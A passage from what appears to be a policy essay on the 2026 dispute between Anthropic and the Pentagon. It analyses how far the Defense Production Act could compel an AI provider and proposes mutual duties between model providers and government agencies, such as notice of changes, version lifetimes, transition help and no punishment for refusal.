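The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, gives the President broad power to direct private industry for national defense. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, but no court has decided whether the government can force an AI company to supply a model without the company's limits. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between the demands Hegseth could have made.

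Under the Act, the government could clearly have demanded that its orders be filled before other customers', and agencies regularly use this power, including for software. But the Pentagon already had Claude and was not waiting behind other customers to get it.

A demand for Claude without the contractual limits would have relied on the Act's broader powers to make a company accept a contract and to allocate its services "upon such conditions" as the President thinks necessary. The government could argue that it was asking only for different terms, since the model and its weights would stay the same. Anthropic could reply that unrestricted Claude was a new product, since it sold that to nobody. The Act's rules generally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Charlie Bullock, who has written about the Act and AI, thinks neither argument is a "slam dunk." Rozenshtein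 thinks the Act's broad wording arguably favors the government.

An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and Anthropic could have argued that the order forced it to express values it rejects. Rozenshtein compares this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused to order Apple to help, though the FBI was relying on a weaker law.

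The copies already on classified networks were limited only by contract, so the government would have needed different terms but no retraining. The legal difficulty of forcing retraining matters for the next version.

Such an order would have reversed the usual bargaining positions, because a provider that must supply its product cannot threaten to leave. Refusing carries criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and go straight to court. He quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, as saying that the mere availability of such a power can be "sufficient leverage."

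It wasn't enough in this case. Anthropic refused, and by February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favor of the designation, according to Endrias and Rozenshtein in Lawfare. The threat may have worked better on other companies. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute argued that blacklisting Anthropic would show them what the government was willing to do. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the Act as a tool "to extort American companies," in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

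Warren supports a strong Defense Production Act but thinks this use would destroy the consensus behind it. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects to the law more generally, because presidents of both parties have used it to intervene in the economy under an expanding definition of defense. The power may also lapse. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported in September that the Act was set to expire in December and that President Trump was citing it as one of the laws he could use against AI threats.

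### The argument for duties on providers

The case for binding providers has four premises:

1. People outside the contract, such as claimants waiting for rent money, suffer when a model changes or disappears.
2. The agency can't replace the model in the time it has.
3. The provider can prevent much of the harm for less than the harm would cost.
4. Agencies won't get enough protection by bargaining.

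The first premise is hard to dispute, and the second is true of the benefits office and was true of the Pentagon. The third depends on the earlier illustrative comparison between running an old model for longer and working by hand, but the difference is large enough that the premise would hold even if the comparison were far off.

The fourth argument is the weakest. A single office has little bargaining power, but GSA could negotiate for every agency at once, so the argument supports a standard contract term better than a law covering every customer. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a Vanderbilt University policy paper, goes further and recommends a neutrality requirement for companies that supply models to other businesses, because many of these suppliers also sell applications and so have a conflict of interest. That seems relevant to OpenAI and Cursor, since OpenAI also makes a programming tool,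 but less relevant to a benefits office, which has no competitors.

Advance notice is the least burdensome duty, and the best objection to it is that some changes can't wait. If a provider had to give 60 days' notice before blocking a way around its safeguards, attackers could use the method for two more months, and the notice might help them find it. Emergency fixes should therefore be exempt. Providers would still need to tell agencies about a fix the same day, because it could block legitimate work. Anthropic, for example, deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless.

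The exemption needs a limit, or providers could call any inconvenient change an emergency. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would rate each bypass by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes and how easily others could find it. A contract could exempt only fixes for bypasses in the most severe class. But by Anthropic's account, the bypass that led to the June shutdown revealed nothing beyond what weaker models could do, so it would probably have scored low. The government still treated it as urgent, so a contract would have to specify who decides whether a fix is urgent.

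**A minimum life for each version** costs much more. A provider that releases a model every two months and keeps each one for 18 months would have to run nine at once, all of which need chips and engineers. Large companies can manage this, and Microsoft already promises 18 months for many models, but a small developer might stop selling to the government. The duty could instead require the provider to quote a price for keeping a version running, or to let a cloud company host it. For the benefits office, 18 months would leave about 400 days of use after preparation, compared with 218 under a one-year guarantee.

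A provider has reason to resist a duty to **help with transition**, since that means helping a competitor take its customer. Anthropic still offered the Pentagon this help at a nominal cost. The duty can be narrow, covering documentation, the return of stored prompts, and access to the old model for comparison. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the Pentagon needs rights to modify its AI systems, possibly without the original contractor. Providers of closed models are unlikely to hand over their weights for this purpose, but an agency could insist on owning the prompts, tests and agents that an integrator builds for it.

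A ban on abrupt withdrawal is the hardest to justify, because leaving may be the only way a provider can enforce its limits. Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* makes this point about OpenAI, which said publicly that it could terminate its contract if the government breached it. A provider that had to stay for 147 days might spend them supporting a use it considered seriously wrong. Another Just Security article argues that the promise of "lawful purposes" gives the provider little protection, because the meaning of "lawful" depends partly on classified interpretations the company can't see.

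Joel Thayer holds that a company should not stay in the business while controlling lawful uses. This position protects an agency from interruptions, but it means that a company that objects to a use after signing can only quit the business.

It is probably best to separate the disputed use from the rest of the service. If the signed contract excluded that use, the provider could stop supporting it at once, but would have to keep everything else running until the agency had moved to a replacement. For example, if the benefits office began using its model to search claimants' private messages, the provider could block those searches and still let the office use the model to summarize claim files. This works when the model runs on the provider's own servers. On an isolated military network, the provider can neither see the use nor stop it, so enforcing a limit there requires an inspector with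 a security clearance whom both sides accept.

None of these duties would help against a government order like the one in June, so governments would have to accept duties too.

### What governments owe

The duty to **avoid relying on one model** follows from the same economics. If an agency could have prepared a fallback and chose not to, it is unfair to hold the provider responsible for the whole loss. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, recommends considering redundancy across several models but warns that it could be "costly and inefficient" (Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*). His warning matters most for small offices and for work that only one model does well. In those cases, the agency should at least record that it has accepted the risk.

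According to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026), the Pentagon now uses open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron alongside models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and application developers choose which to use. A supplier can't withdraw a model the Pentagon has downloaded, so having one limits what other suppliers can demand, even if their models are better.

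Governments should also pay to keep an old version running, since doing so costs the provider money. But a provider could shorten its standard notice and then charge customers who have no time to leave for an extension that restores the lost weeks. This is another reason to fix the price of an extension at signing.

The third duty is **not to punish refusal**. Duffy quotes a Pentagon official who told Axios, before the deadline, that the department would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price" for forcing it to disentangle the company's tools. She argues that such threats make every safety commitment in a military contract depend on the government's willingness to respect it. They also discourage the investment the government wants, because a company that expects to lose its other customers after a disagreement has good reason not to build a classified version.

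The main reply is that a government must be free to drop a supplier it can't rely on. Endrias and Rozenshtein, who think the measures against Anthropic had serious legal problems, still accept that Claude raised concerns about reliability. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic dispute proves sovereign AI is next economic battleground* puts the case more strongly, saying that when the government doesn't control its own systems, "taxpayers are funding someone else's leverage," and that the two sides should have settled the disputed terms before the first contract. That is good advice, but the Pentagon had originally agreed to Anthropic's limits.

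Choosing another supplier is different from punishing the first one, and the scope of a measure usually shows which it is. By this test, Hegseth's original ban on contractors was a punishment, because cutting Anthropic out of work unrelated to defense did nothing to make military systems more reliable. A government could accept a duty not to punish suppliers and still buy from whomever it liked.

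Tillipman, Rozenshtein and Duffy all want Congress to set the rules for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Tillipman's reason is that a contract binds only its parties, who can rewrite it, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did within days. Rozenshtein argues that if Congress had set limits, Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military and Hegseth's threat would never have arisen. A law would also settle the most contested terms, so neither side could use the other's dependence to change them. But Congress could instead require suppliers to accept every lawful use, and a provider that objected would then have to decide whether to sell to the military at all.
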